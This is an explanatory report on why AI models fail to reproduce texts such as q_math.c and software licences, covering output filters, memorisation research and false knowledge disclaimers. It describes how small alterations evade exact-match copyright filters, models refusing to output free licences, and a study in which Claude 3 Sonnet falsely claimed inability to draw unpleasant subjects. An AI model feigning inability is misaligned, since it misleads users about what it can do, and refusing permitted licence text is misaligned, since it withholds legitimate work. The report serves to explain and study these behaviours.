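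Google's *Troubleshooting guide* recommends making the prompt as unique as possible and raising the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Both changes should make the text less like its source, which helps someone who wants original prose but not someone who needs an exact transcript.

GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type, has a more clearly specified filter. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes an option introduced that June that let users block suggestions of 150 or more characters that matched public code, ignoring spaces and line breaks. The current filter compares each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in total, with an index of the public repositories on GitHub. Depending on the user's settings, GitHub then discards matches or shows them with a link to the source and its licence. GitHub says that under 1% of suggestions match.

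150 characters is only about four lines of code. The inverse square root routine in q_math.c is several times longer and appears in many public repositories, so an exact copy should trigger the check easily. With blocking on, the programmer gets no suggestion and cannot tell whether one was blocked or the model produced none. But Copilot's coding agent, which works on tasks in the background, does not support blocking. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), the agent keeps the matching code and highlights it in its log, even when the user's policy is set to block. The same routine could therefore be blocked as an inline suggestion but appear in the agent's work with its source attached.

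Microsoft sells a detection service that other developers can add to their products, with different limits for different kinds of text. More than 11 words of a song's lyrics count as harmful, as do more than 200 characters copied from a news article. For recipes, the limit is 40 characters of anecdote or creative description, but plain lists of ingredients are acceptable. Books are not among the four categories of text, so the documentation gives no reason to expect the service to catch a page of a novel. A separate detector covers code from GitHub. Its index ends on 6 April 2023, so it could include q_math.c, which is older.

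The service flags a match, and the developer decides whether to block or revise the output. Two apps with the same model and detector can therefore show users different outputs.

### Filters that block free licences

Claude users have reported particularly clear false alarms, many of them involving free software licences. Developers often include the full text of the GNU General Public License (GPL), or its relative the AGPL, in a project so that anyone who copies the program knows the terms. Each licence begins by allowing everyone to copy it word for word but forbidding changes, so a paraphrase would be useless.

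In May 2026 a developer posting as freedomben reported in *Tell HN* that Claude had failed to add the AGPL to three projects. The most recent attempt had ended with the error "Output blocked by content filtering policy", and the developer had reproduced the problem four times. mccoyb describes a similar failure in more detail in *Claude Code fails to fetch or create the GPL v3.0 license*. Claude Code tried to download the GPL but failed because the website was rejecting requests. It then tried to write the licence itself, and the filter blocked the output. When mccoyb pasted the whole licence into the prompt, Claude Code created the file.

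The download had failed, so the model must have been writing from its weights. It had presumably got much of the text right for a filter to recognise it. The failure to deliver the licence is therefore modest evidence that the model had memorised it, though a user would naturally conclude the opposite. Pasting may have helped because the filter discounts text that is already in the prompt, or the second attempt may just have been lucky. Google's filter apparently does not reliably discount such text, given what happened to the legal assistant.

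In *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?*, Anthropic says this error generally results from its efforts to stop Claude from reproducing existing material, and acknowledges that it also affects users who weren't trying to get such material. Anthropic also warns that it may suspend people who repeatedly try to elicit copyrighted text, so running hundreds of tests on song lyrics could put an account at risk.

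The filter is part of the API, so it also affects other products that use the model. In *How to turn this off?*, a user of Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several companies, complained about the same error. Cursor blamed Claude's safety filters, saying that the filtering happens at the model provider and that Cursor can't turn it off. The user disagreed and attached a licence file of 11.1 KB, about the size of the standard Apache 2.0 licence. Given Anthropic's own explanation, the user was probably right that the error had nothing to do with safety.

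The error can also appear with no text before it. If the filter stops a response before Claude has finished thinking or begun any text, Claude Code sends the request once more and shows the error only if the filter stops that response too, so one error then represents two blocked attempts.

gentic.news' *Anthropic Blocks Claude from Outputting GPL, Apache, 7 Other Licenses*, an AI-written summary of a Reddit post, reports a widely repeated test in which a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 13 licences word for word and got five. The refusals probably came from the model and not from a filter on its output, because they were sentences such as "I'm not able to reproduce the full license text verbatim". Length fits the results better than the article's explanation that Anthropic wants to avoid copyleft licences. The five licences the model reproduced, among them MIT and two versions of BSD, each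 take up less than a page, whereas the GPL runs to more than 5,000 words. The model also refused Apache 2.0, which is not copyleft because it doesn't require modified versions to carry the same terms.

### Why near-copies get through

A filter that looks for exact matches needs an unbroken run of identical text. Suppose a model writes 3,000 characters of a known file and gets every hundredth character wrong. The output is 99% identical to the original, but no matching run is longer than 99 characters, so a check for 150 consecutive matching characters finds nothing. Renaming a variable or rewording a comment every few lines would have the same effect, though a programmer would still recognise the file at once.

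Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a defence that stopped a model from producing any exact copy of its training data. The model still produced memorised text with small alterations, sometimes from unmodified prompts. When the defence blocked the exact next word, the model could output a close alternative and then continue with the original text.

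An exact-match filter distorts the evidence available to someone studying the outputs, because it removes text the model reproduces perfectly and lets through text with small errors. If every copy of the inverse square root routine that a product outputs contains a small mistake, the model may have memorised the routine imperfectly, or the filter may have removed all the perfect copies.

Looser matching catches more near-copies but also raises more false alarms. Microsoft's limit for news also covers passages "substantially similar" to an article, and Google's message refers to resemblance. Contracts, court reports and regulatory filings share a lot of standard language, which may be why developers who work with them complain about RECITATION. No matching method can find a text that is missing from the index. Copilot's check leaves out private repositories and code hosted outside GitHub,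 so output that passes it may still be an exact copy of code from those sources.

### From the visible sign to the likely layer

An app and the API can behave differently because of moderation as well as the system prompt. Dai and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, describe ChatGPT as running both the user's prompt and the model's reply through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate classifier for things such as violence and sexual content. Developers using the API can choose whether to call it. The classifier flagged 2.4% of the Wikipedia articles, mostly for violence, including biographical text about the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. If ChatGPT withholds a violent page of a novel but the API supplies it, moderation is as plausible a cause as a copyright rule.

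| Visible sign | Likely layer | Chat app and API |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal in the model's own words, equally common in both | Training | Continues through the API with no system prompt |
| A refusal that is common in the app but rare through the API | System prompt or a hidden reminder | Anthropic's published prompts do not apply to the API, but a third-party tool may add its own |
| A refusal that starts with one message and disappears when the user rewords it in a new conversation | A reminder triggered by a classifier, or training | The app does not show the reminder; its absence from the API is not certain |
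| An error that blames the prompt, before any output | A check on the input | The API often gives a code or reason; an app may show only a general message |
| "Output blocked by content filtering policy" | Anthropic's output filter | Also appears in tools that call the API, such as Claude Code and Cursor |
| Text that breaks off without comment | An output filter, a length limit or a lost connection | Gemini's API distinguishes RECITATION from MAX_TOKENS; an app user may see only the fragment |
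| Text that breaks off with an offer to continue | The model | Can occur in both |
| No Copilot suggestion where one seems likely | Copilot's filter, or no suggestion from the model | The filter belongs to Copilot, so it does not apply to the same model elsewhere |
| A summary or altered text in place of the original | The model, because of a rule or because it cannot recall the text | Can occur in both |

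## When the text was never stored

Rules and filters matter only if the model could otherwise produce the text. A large model trains on far more material than it can reproduce, so when it disclaims knowledge of an ordinary web page or source file, the disclaimer is usually true. This is less certain for q_math.c because so many people have copied it.

### How many copies the model saw

The number of copies in the training data matters most in determining whether a model memorises a text. *FictionalQA* (2025), which introduces a dataset for studying memorisation, calls the effect of repetition the most widely corroborated result in this area.

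The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, Wikipedia articles and other texts into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They randomly assigned each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies. To keep the counts accurate, they first removed 7,540 documents that matched one of the texts.

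Training on four copies of a Wikipedia passage was enough for the 8-billion-parameter model to assign it a measurably higher probability than an unseen passage. But the model did not reproduce such passages exactly more often than unseen ones until it had been trained on 16 copies.

These counts applied to a training set of 100 billion tokens. When Wei and colleagues used 500 billion tokens, the same number of copies had less effect, and they concluded that memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to the whole training set. Sixteen copies in 100 billion tokens is the same proportion as 2,400 copies in 15 trillion, the amount used for Llama 3. A large commercial model probably needs fewer copies than that, because bigger models memorise text after fewer repetitions.

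Memorisation also depends on when the copies appear in training. The finished 1-billion-parameter model had not memorised copies that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but it memorised more when they all appeared in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. Outsiders rarely know the order in which a developer used its data, so they can't rule out that a model memorised a file and later lost it.

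Models seem to memorise famous texts better mainly because those texts have more copies in the training data. Wei and colleagues expected their models to memorise popular books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, better than unpopular ones, because other web pages discuss the popular books. When the number of copies was equal, the smaller model showed no noticeable difference between the two groups, and the larger model showed only a slight difference.

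Models do sometimes reproduce text that appeared only once in their training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examines the long passages that Comma, a model trained on openly licensed text, copies when it writes without a prompt. In 40% of the outputs with a copied passage of at least 50 tokens, the opening of the longest such passage occurred 100 times or more in the training data. In 18% it occurred only once. The chance that any particular text with one copy is memorised is much smaller than 18%, because far more of the training data occurs once than a hundred times. Some of the 18% may also be predictable text that the model could have written without memorising it, like the list of medical abbreviations that Pythia completed.

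Developers remove duplicates before training, partly to prevent memorisation. Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that removing exact repeats cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold, according to *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicate text. *Merlin* also cites a 2024 finding by Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye that near-duplicates contribute about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as exact copies.

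Near-duplicates of q_math.c could matter a lot, because programmers who built on the Quake III code published their own versions of the file, often with small changes. A tool that matches only exact copies will miss the changed versions.

### Why a model cannot store everything

A model's size limits how much it can memorise. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small models on random sequences of tokens. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can only predict them better than chance by memorising them. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a list of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits of information and each sequence carried 704. As the researchers added more sequences, the total a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million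 parameters could hold about 5,100 of these sequences.

At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Spread over 15 trillion training tokens, this comes to about 0.002 bits per token:

8 billion × 3.6 bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.0019 bits per token

Real text needs less storage than random tokens because a model can predict much of it. Suppose that, for prose it hasn't seen, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight. It would then need to store three bits per token to reproduce the text exactly. Storing all 15 trillion tokens would take 45 trillion bits, over 1,500 times the model's capacity. Even if it used none of its capacity for grammar, facts or reasoning, it could hold at most about 0.06% of its training data.

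That is still 9.6 billion tokens. A novel of 100,000 tokens would need about 300,000 bits, or 37.5 kilobytes, so the same model could in principle hold 96,000 such novels. A 10,000-token source file would use about a millionth of its capacity. The model therefore can't memorise everything, but it has room for any particular book or file.

The number of copies of a text in the training data largely determines whether the model uses its limited capacity to memorise it. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the model's total prediction error. Memorising a novel that appears 1,000 times improves the predictions for all 1,000 copies, but takes up no more space than memorising one that appears once. When a text has only one copy, the model can usually reduce its error more by learning something that helps with many other documents, such as how novels in general are written.

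Another experiment by Morris and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained models on real web text after removing every duplicate, then asked them to complete 64-token sequences from the first 32 tokens. With very little training data, the models completed every sequence correctly. As the data grew, their success rate fell until it almost exactly matched their rate on text they had never seen, which means the few remaining successes came from good guessing.

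Estimates of capacity vary with the method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, based on two earlier studies. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits in an experiment with random labels. The shortfall for an 8-billion-parameter model is so large that the conclusion is the same with any of these figures.

The shortfall is much smaller for the biggest current models. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, describes its Kimi K3.1 Pro as a 3-trillion-parameter-class model. At 3.6 bits each, 3 trillion parameters could hold 10.8 trillion bits. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that Meta used up to 40 trillion tokens for its Llama 4 models. If Kimi's training set were that large, the model would have about 0.27 bits of capacity per token, enough to store about a tenth of the text at three bits per token. This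 is a long extrapolation, since Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models of up to 20 million parameters. But it suggests that limited capacity is a weaker reason to believe a very large model's disclaimer than a small one's.

### Distinctive texts and long ones

Text that follows familiar patterns is easier to memorise. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab inserted passages into a model's training data at a fixed rate, some intact and some with their tokens shuffled. Models that had already learned the structure of language had more trouble memorising the shuffled versions. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) reports that large enough models are less likely to memorise structurally complex sequences that appear a moderate number of times, but that the trend reverses in models with little capacity.

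In q_math.c, a loop that adds up three coordinates looks like thousands of other loops, so a model needs to store little to reproduce it. The inverse square root routine contains a strange constant, 0x5f3759df, which no model could guess, but a model can memorise it because the routine has been copied so many times. If an equally strange constant appeared in a file that nobody had copied, the model would probably not memorise it, even if it could write plausible code around it. Distinctive text is therefore harder to memorise, but when a model does reproduce it, that is better evidence of memorisation.

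A model is less likely to memorise all of a long text than all of a short one, because it has to store every part and people copy some parts more often than others. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, has memorised most of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but one stretch of about 45,000 characters is largely missing. Giving the model 800 tokens of the book at a time instead of 50 did not fill the gap.

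### What 14 models kept of 200 books

That result comes from Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used for training. They picked 100 at random and chose the other 100 themselves, including bestsellers, obscure academic works and books by authors who were suing Meta.

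For each book, they gave the model 50 tokens of the text and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters to the end of the book. They counted a continuation as extractable if its probability was at least one in 1,000. The table gives the share of each book's characters that fell within an extractable continuation.

| Book | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 8B |
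|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 96.3% | 58.2% | 2.6% |
| *On Liberty* | 90.8% | 80.5% | 23.1% |
| *Pride and Prejudice* | 84.2% | 27.3% | 56.9% |
| *1984* | 81.2% | 30.6% | 16.2% |
| *The Alchemist* | 49.1% | 5.8% | 2.9% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 14.2% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| *Fifty Shades of Grey* | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| *The Art of Bonsai* | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

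Most of the 200 books were like those at the bottom, scoring below 2% even for Llama 3.1 70B, which memorised more than any other model in the study. On passages drawn at random from Books3, its success rate was about 0.6%. That low average includes a few books that the model has memorised almost completely. It has memorised almost all of the novel *1984*, but the figure for that book is lower because the Books3 edition includes an editor's foreword and an appendix that the model has not memorised.

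Sales are a poor guide to what a model has memorised, because a book can sell millions of copies without many of them reaching a training set. *Fifty Shades of Grey* was one of the best-selling novels of its time, yet Llama 3.1 70B has memorised far less of it than of *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill's 1859 philosophical essay. *On Liberty* is out of copyright, so anyone may post it online, and students and scholars have quoted it for over a century and a half.

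Models of similar size also differed a lot. For the first Harry Potter book, Llama 1 65B scored 34.8%, Llama 2 70B 36.4% and Llama 3 70B 93.7%. Meta had used Books3 for all three. The training data had grown from around 1 trillion tokens to 15 trillion, and Wei and colleagues' findings suggest this should have weakened the memory of any one book. But Meta had also added books from LibGen, a pirate library, and extra copies from there may explain the increase. A disclaimer from one version of a model is therefore poor evidence of what the next version has memorised.

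A model can score low on a text it has stored. Toni Morrison's *Beloved* scored about 12.5% with 50-token prompts, but when Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B 800 tokens at a time, the figure rose to nearly 80%. Much of the book was in the weights, so the figures in the table are minimums.

### Gaps that developers make on purpose

Developers also deliberately leave material out of the training data. Phi 4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, was trained mostly on artificially generated text and not on whole copyrighted books. Cooper and colleagues included it to check that their method did not find memorisation where there was none.

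Phi 4 nevertheless reproduced a few passages from *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention, and the model had probably learned them from other sources. A developer that excludes a work may still train on other documents that quote it or that contain the passages it quotes. For example, it could remove every Quake III repository from its data and still train on articles that print the inverse square root routine.

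Such an exclusion is also hard to detect from the outside. Phi 4 scored 1.7% on the first Harry Potter book. Llama 2 13B, a model of nearly the same size that did train on the book, scored only 3.0%. Someone who saw only those two scores would have little reason to think that just one of the developers had left the book out.

Some developers filter by subject. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed material related to cyberattacks to limit misuse while keeping general coding skills. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the safety measures. The filtered model still did better than its predecessor.

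Suppose Kimi K3.1 Pro then says that it does not know the source code of the Mirai malware. The lower score does not show that this is true, because the test measures a skill rather than recall of particular texts. Moonshot also removed cyberattack tasks from reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. Having less practice would lower the model's score without removing any Mirai code from its weights. A model that had never seen Mirai could still be good at finding vulnerabilities, because it understands code in general.

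Which data Moonshot filtered also matters. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed the material from mid-training, a later stage that uses more selected data, and from reinforcement learning. If it did not filter the much larger pretraining data as thoroughly, Mirai may have appeared there many times. Removing it from the later stages would then weaken the model's memory of it but not necessarily erase it.

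Even a thorough filter misses some copies. If a program appears 1,000 times in the training data and a filter catches 95% of the copies, 50 remain. Those are likely to be the unusual ones, such as a listing in a lecture or a fragment in a forum post, so the model might retain parts of the program but not all of it. The drop from 90.5% to 81.0% shows only that the measures as a whole had an effect, so an investigator who wants to show that a particular text is absent has to test for that text.

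### Signs of a real gap

Before testing a model, an investigator can often judge how likely it is that the text was never stored. Publication after the training cutoff is the strongest sign. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the cutoff for Llama 3.1. For one, Emily Henry's novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, they found nothing extractable apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. Among some 62,000 continuations, the most probable one outside those exceptions had about a one in 10 quadrillion chance of being generated.

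An investigator needs to date a text by its first appearance anywhere, because a novel published in 2025 may have begun as a serial on a website in 2021, and a new source file may contain old code. The investigator also needs to switch off web search, since a model with search can copy a text published yesterday.

For older texts, the number of copies online is a better guide than reputation. The investigator can search for a distinctive line from the middle of the text in quotation marks, or use a code search engine for a source file. If the only result is one little-known repository, the model has probably not memorised the file. Hundreds of results make memorisation plausible, though the developer may have removed most of the duplicates from the training data. Where that data is public, the investigator can count the copies directly, as the Stanford AI Lab researchers did for Pythia with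 a search tool called infini-gram.

Obscurity is useful evidence that a text was never stored mainly when it reflects a lack of copies. A forgotten Victorian sermon may be on a dozen free library sites, while a well-reviewed recent novel may be online only behind a paywall. Obscure texts can also contain well-known ones. Many unknown programs include the full GPL, and a model may reproduce the licence perfectly without having memorised anything else in the program.

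Model size affects all of these judgements. So many copies of q_math.c are online that there is no strong reason to expect a very large model to have failed to memorise it. A denial from an 8-billion-parameter model is much easier to believe. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on *Harry Potter*, but 50-token prompts could extract less than 3% of it.

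## When a model says it does not know the text

A very large model has the capacity to memorise q_math.c and has probably trained on many copies of it. If it still answers "I don't have that file memorised", the reliability of that answer depends on how the model produces it. Researchers have worked this out in some detail for questions about people, films and other short facts. There is much less evidence about long texts, so part of the argument relies on analogy.

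### Declining by default

The most detailed account is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which Anthropic's researchers published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, their site for research on how models work internally. They traced how features affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of that period. A feature is a pattern of activity inside a model that tends to appear with one recognisable thing, such as basketball or an unfamiliar surname.

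The researchers gave Haiku a name it has no information about, Michael Batkin, and asked which sport he plays. When they left out the chat formatting and had it complete a sentence about Batkin, as a model fresh from pretraining would, it chose pickleball. In the chat format, it apologised and said it could not find a definitive record of such a sports figure, although it had not searched any records.

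The apology came from a group of "can't answer" features. Almost any chat request activates them, so Haiku tends to decline by default, and an unfamiliar name strengthens that tendency. When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan instead, features for well-known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Haiku replied "Basketball".

To test this account, the researchers changed the features directly. When they strengthened the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened them during the Jordan question, it sometimes gave answers such as "Underspecified". But strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be far stronger than the features' natural activity. The researchers accept that they have found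 only part of the mechanism.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found something similar in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features responded almost exclusively to one group or the other. The main feature for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called *20 Angry Men*. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened this feature, the smallest Gemma model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous player. When they removed it, refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

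The researchers had found these features in Gemma before post-training, yet they also controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training had apparently connected an existing signal of familiarity to the words "I don't know". The unknown-name signal also reduced the model's attention to the name while it retrieved facts about it. A wrong signal could therefore keep the model from retrieving a fact as well as from stating it.

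### A familiar title and a missing text

In these experiments, "known" means that the model can supply a few facts. Most large models could do that for q_math.c, because a model can learn from a handful of articles which game the file belongs to and which routine made it famous. Memorising the file takes many copies of it in the training data, so a model can recognise the title without having memorised the text.

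Haiku made a comparable mistake with academic papers. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about the less well-known Josh Batson, it replied that it could not confidently name one. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku declined that question too. They suggest that his familiar name overrode Haiku's default of declining, even though it did not have the answer. With source code, the same mistake would lead a model to invent the contents of q_math.c.

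A model can also memorise a text without connecting it to its title. Emily Dickinson left most of her poems untitled, so readers know them by their first lines and scholars by numbers. A model may have memorised "Because I could not stop for Death" and still not connect it with "poem 479", its number in R. W. Franklin's edition. Programmers have pasted the inverse square root routine into many other files, so a model could know the routine perfectly and still say, mistakenly but without pretence, that it doesn't know the original file.

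If no rule or filter interferes, these are the likeliest answers to a request by title:

| | Text memorised | Text not memorised |
|---|---|---|
| Title familiar | The text, or parts of it | An invented text, or a true disclaimer from a more cautious model |
| Title unfamiliar | A false disclaimer | A true disclaimer |

### How often models misjudge what they know

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured both kinds of error in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. At the point where a model is about to write its first token, they took the token with the highest score among those that begin an answer, and the highest among those that begin a phrase such as "don't know". They then calculated the difference:

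margin = score of best answering token − score of best declining token

A positive margin means the model is more likely to answer than to decline. The sign matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases, so the first token nearly always determines whether the model answers. By this measure, the models declined about 32% of the questions they should have answered and answered about 30% of those they should have declined.

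These rates don't apply directly to q_math.c. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately used questions that had no definite answer or whose accompanying documents lacked the information needed to answer them. A request for a source file has a correct answer even if the model hasn't memorised the file.

Their account also differs from Anthropic's. In Haiku, declining is the default and recognition overrides it. In the ten open models, the parts that favour answering mostly act in earlier layers, while those that favour declining act later and are often too weak to reverse the outcome. Both accounts may be right about the models and questions they cover, in which case some models would be more prone to false disclaimers and others to invented text.

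*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports that, when asked about little-known people, some models in its panel often replied "unknown", while others always produced a confident biography. If a model in the second group said it did not know q_math.c, that answer would be unusual for the model, which makes a special rule or training on such requests a more likely cause.

Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, tested how closely refusals match ignorance in 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. They first allowed each model to decline questions, then made it answer the ones it had declined. They then estimated the rank correlation between a model's chance of declining a question and its chance of getting it wrong. A score of 1 means the model always declines more readily when it is more likely to be wrong, and 0 means the two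 are unrelated.

On questions drawn from Wikipedia, five open models averaged 0.48. Their refusals were informative about what they knew, but with a lot of error. Telling models to be cautious made them decline more often, but not much better at choosing which questions to decline. A model's developer mattered more than its size, and the Claude models scored highest. All 16 models are now old, so the ranking may no longer hold.

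### Recall that depends on the cue

A request by title tests only one way of reaching the text. In their work on lost keys, Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models had stored almost as many facts about obscure subjects as about popular ones. The gap was a few percentage points for storage but often more than 25 for recall. The models also struggled when a question reversed the order in which the source text mentioned two things, though in a multiple-choice test they recognised the right answer as easily as when the order was kept. A model might similarly name the poem from its first line but fail to produce the first line from the poem's number.

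Sometimes a single token is enough to correct the failure. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, asked 16 open models factual questions and then supplied the first token of the correct answer. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token, depending on the model. A random first token lowered accuracy, so the benefit did not come merely from starting the answer for the model.

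The correct token gives the model some information, since it rules out many wrong answers. But the cue helped most when the model had already ranked that token highly. It corrected about two-thirds of errors when the token had been the model's second to fifth choice, and under a third when the token had ranked below the top thousand. Sok and colleagues also found that if the models reasoned first, they could solve most of the questions that the cue had helped them answer correctly, without needing the cue.

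Starting a disclaimer, like getting the first token wrong, leads the model away from the memorised text. Once a model has written "I don't", the most likely continuation is the rest of the disclaimer, even if the model would have continued the code correctly from its first line.

Longer cues also help. Cues of 800 tokens brought out far more of *Beloved* than cues of 50 did. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) reports that when a prefix is short, the result depends more on the text before it. The opening line of a poem may have only ten tokens, and in a chat it follows the user's request and perhaps a long system prompt. A model that fails to continue from one line may still have memorised the poem.

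An inexact cue can still prompt a model to produce memorised text. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters sometimes produced a memorised continuation after researchers replaced words in the prefix with synonyms or with names of the same kind. These substitutions worked more often than random ones. A user who slightly misremembers an opening line may therefore still get the rest of the text.

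### Correct answers that never appear

Asking a model the same question many times does not always help. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 questions to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions were about someone's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. For each question, they randomly sampled 1,000 answers.

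They then ranked the answers with a probe, a simple classifier trained to judge from a model's internal state whether an answer was correct. For 56% of the questions, every sampled answer was wrong, so the researchers added the correct one to the list. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked this answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. Under stricter conditions, which also required the model to give the answer a probability below 1%, the figure was 7.2%.

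When an answer never appears in 1,000 attempts, its probability is probably below about 0.3%. If it were exactly 0.3%, the chance of missing it every time would be about 5%:

0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. Its samples included "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses", the full answer in the dataset. The probe still ranked "Volvo Buses" first and put "BMW" near the bottom.

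This result has limits, because the ranking came from the researchers' probe and the models never stated it themselves. Picking the right answer from a list is also easier than producing it. All the answers were short names, so the result is weak evidence about long files. But if a model's output can understate what it has stored even for a single name, repeated disclaimers about q_math.c may all result from the same failure of recall, so they are not independent confirmations that the file is missing.

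### "Can't" in place of "won't"

A model may also falsely deny an ability because the request is unwelcome, rather than because it is mistaken about what it knows. Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* (2025) describes an example in Claude 3 Sonnet, which could draw ASCII art (pictures made of text characters). Researchers asked the model whether it was "physically" able to draw a given subject, morality aside, without requiring it to draw the subject.

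When asked whether it could draw a cat, a mango or two friends with text characters, the model answered yes and sometimes produced the drawing. When the subject was a bomb, death or a person bullying another, it replied that it could not draw with text characters at all. It answered yes for a cute puppy but no for a demonic half-starved zombie puppy. In about three quarters of the pairs tested, the model claimed to be able to draw the pleasant subject but not the unpleasant one. No pair split the other way, as some should have if the denials had come only from uncertainty about its drawing ability.

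Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had no internet access, did something similar when asked to search GitHub for code. It listed repositories about "delicious fish" as if it had searched, but when asked about "rotten fish" it replied that it could not search GitHub in real time. The refusal was literally true, but Haiku had applied a stricter meaning of "search" to the less pleasant subject. Anthropic suggests that for "delicious fish" Haiku may have interpreted "search" as searching the repositories it remembered.

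The meaning of "memorised" can shift in the same way. "I don't have that file memorised" can be true of a model that could provide most of the code, if "memorised" means knowing every line exactly. If training has discouraged long quotations, the model might use that strict meaning for q_math.c and a looser one for a short poem.

The evidence for this behaviour is limited. Anthropic selected the examples it published and makes no strong claim about how often the behaviour occurs or why. It also thinks the wording mattered, because asking what a language model can "physically" do may have made the model less certain of its abilities. The tests covered drawing and searching, and nobody has used this kind of test to show that a model denies knowing a text because the text is under copyright.

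There is also some evidence that this behaviour has changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the next model in that line, did not deny that it could draw ASCII art, and Anthropic's constitution now rules out feigned inability. Anthropic recently found that Mythos 5.1 more often asserts known falsehoods when a system prompt tells it to, but this differs from the earlier case because no one had told Claude 3 Sonnet to deny anything. The old results are a good reason to consider this explanation for a disclaimer today, but they do not show how likely it is.

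### Training that teaches disclaimers

Developers want models to say "I don't know" rather than make something up. Google reported that Gemma 2 became more accurate on factual tests when its training included examples of such refusals. Ferrando and colleagues note that Meta documented a similar process for Llama 3.1.

One way to create such examples is to ask a model questions with known answers, find those it keeps getting wrong, and train it to decline them. This procedure can't distinguish facts the model never stored from facts it stored but failed to recall, because both produce wrong answers, so it teaches the model to disclaim both. "I don't know" is then best understood as a prediction that the model would answer wrongly, which can be accurate even when the weights contain the answer.

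Other parts of training encourage models to guess instead. Nguyen and colleagues cite research showing that common training methods and tests reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a disclaimer. A guess with a 10% chance of being correct then scores 0.1 points on average, more than a disclaimer. How readily a model disclaims knowledge depends partly on how its developer balanced the incentives to guess and to disclaim, which may help explain why the developer mattered so much in Pan and colleagues' results.

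A developer might also include training examples in which the model declines to recite a novel, saying it hasn't memorised the text. If the developer didn't check what the model had memorised, the model could learn to say this about long texts in general, including those it has memorised.

Unlearning can produce false disclaimers more directly. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, studied three methods that train a model to refuse questions about the chosen material instead of erasing it. The refusals they looked for include "I cannot", "I don't know" and claims that a subject is outside the model's training. After unlearning, such a claim can be false, because the developer trained the model on the material twice, first to learn it and then to refuse questions about it.

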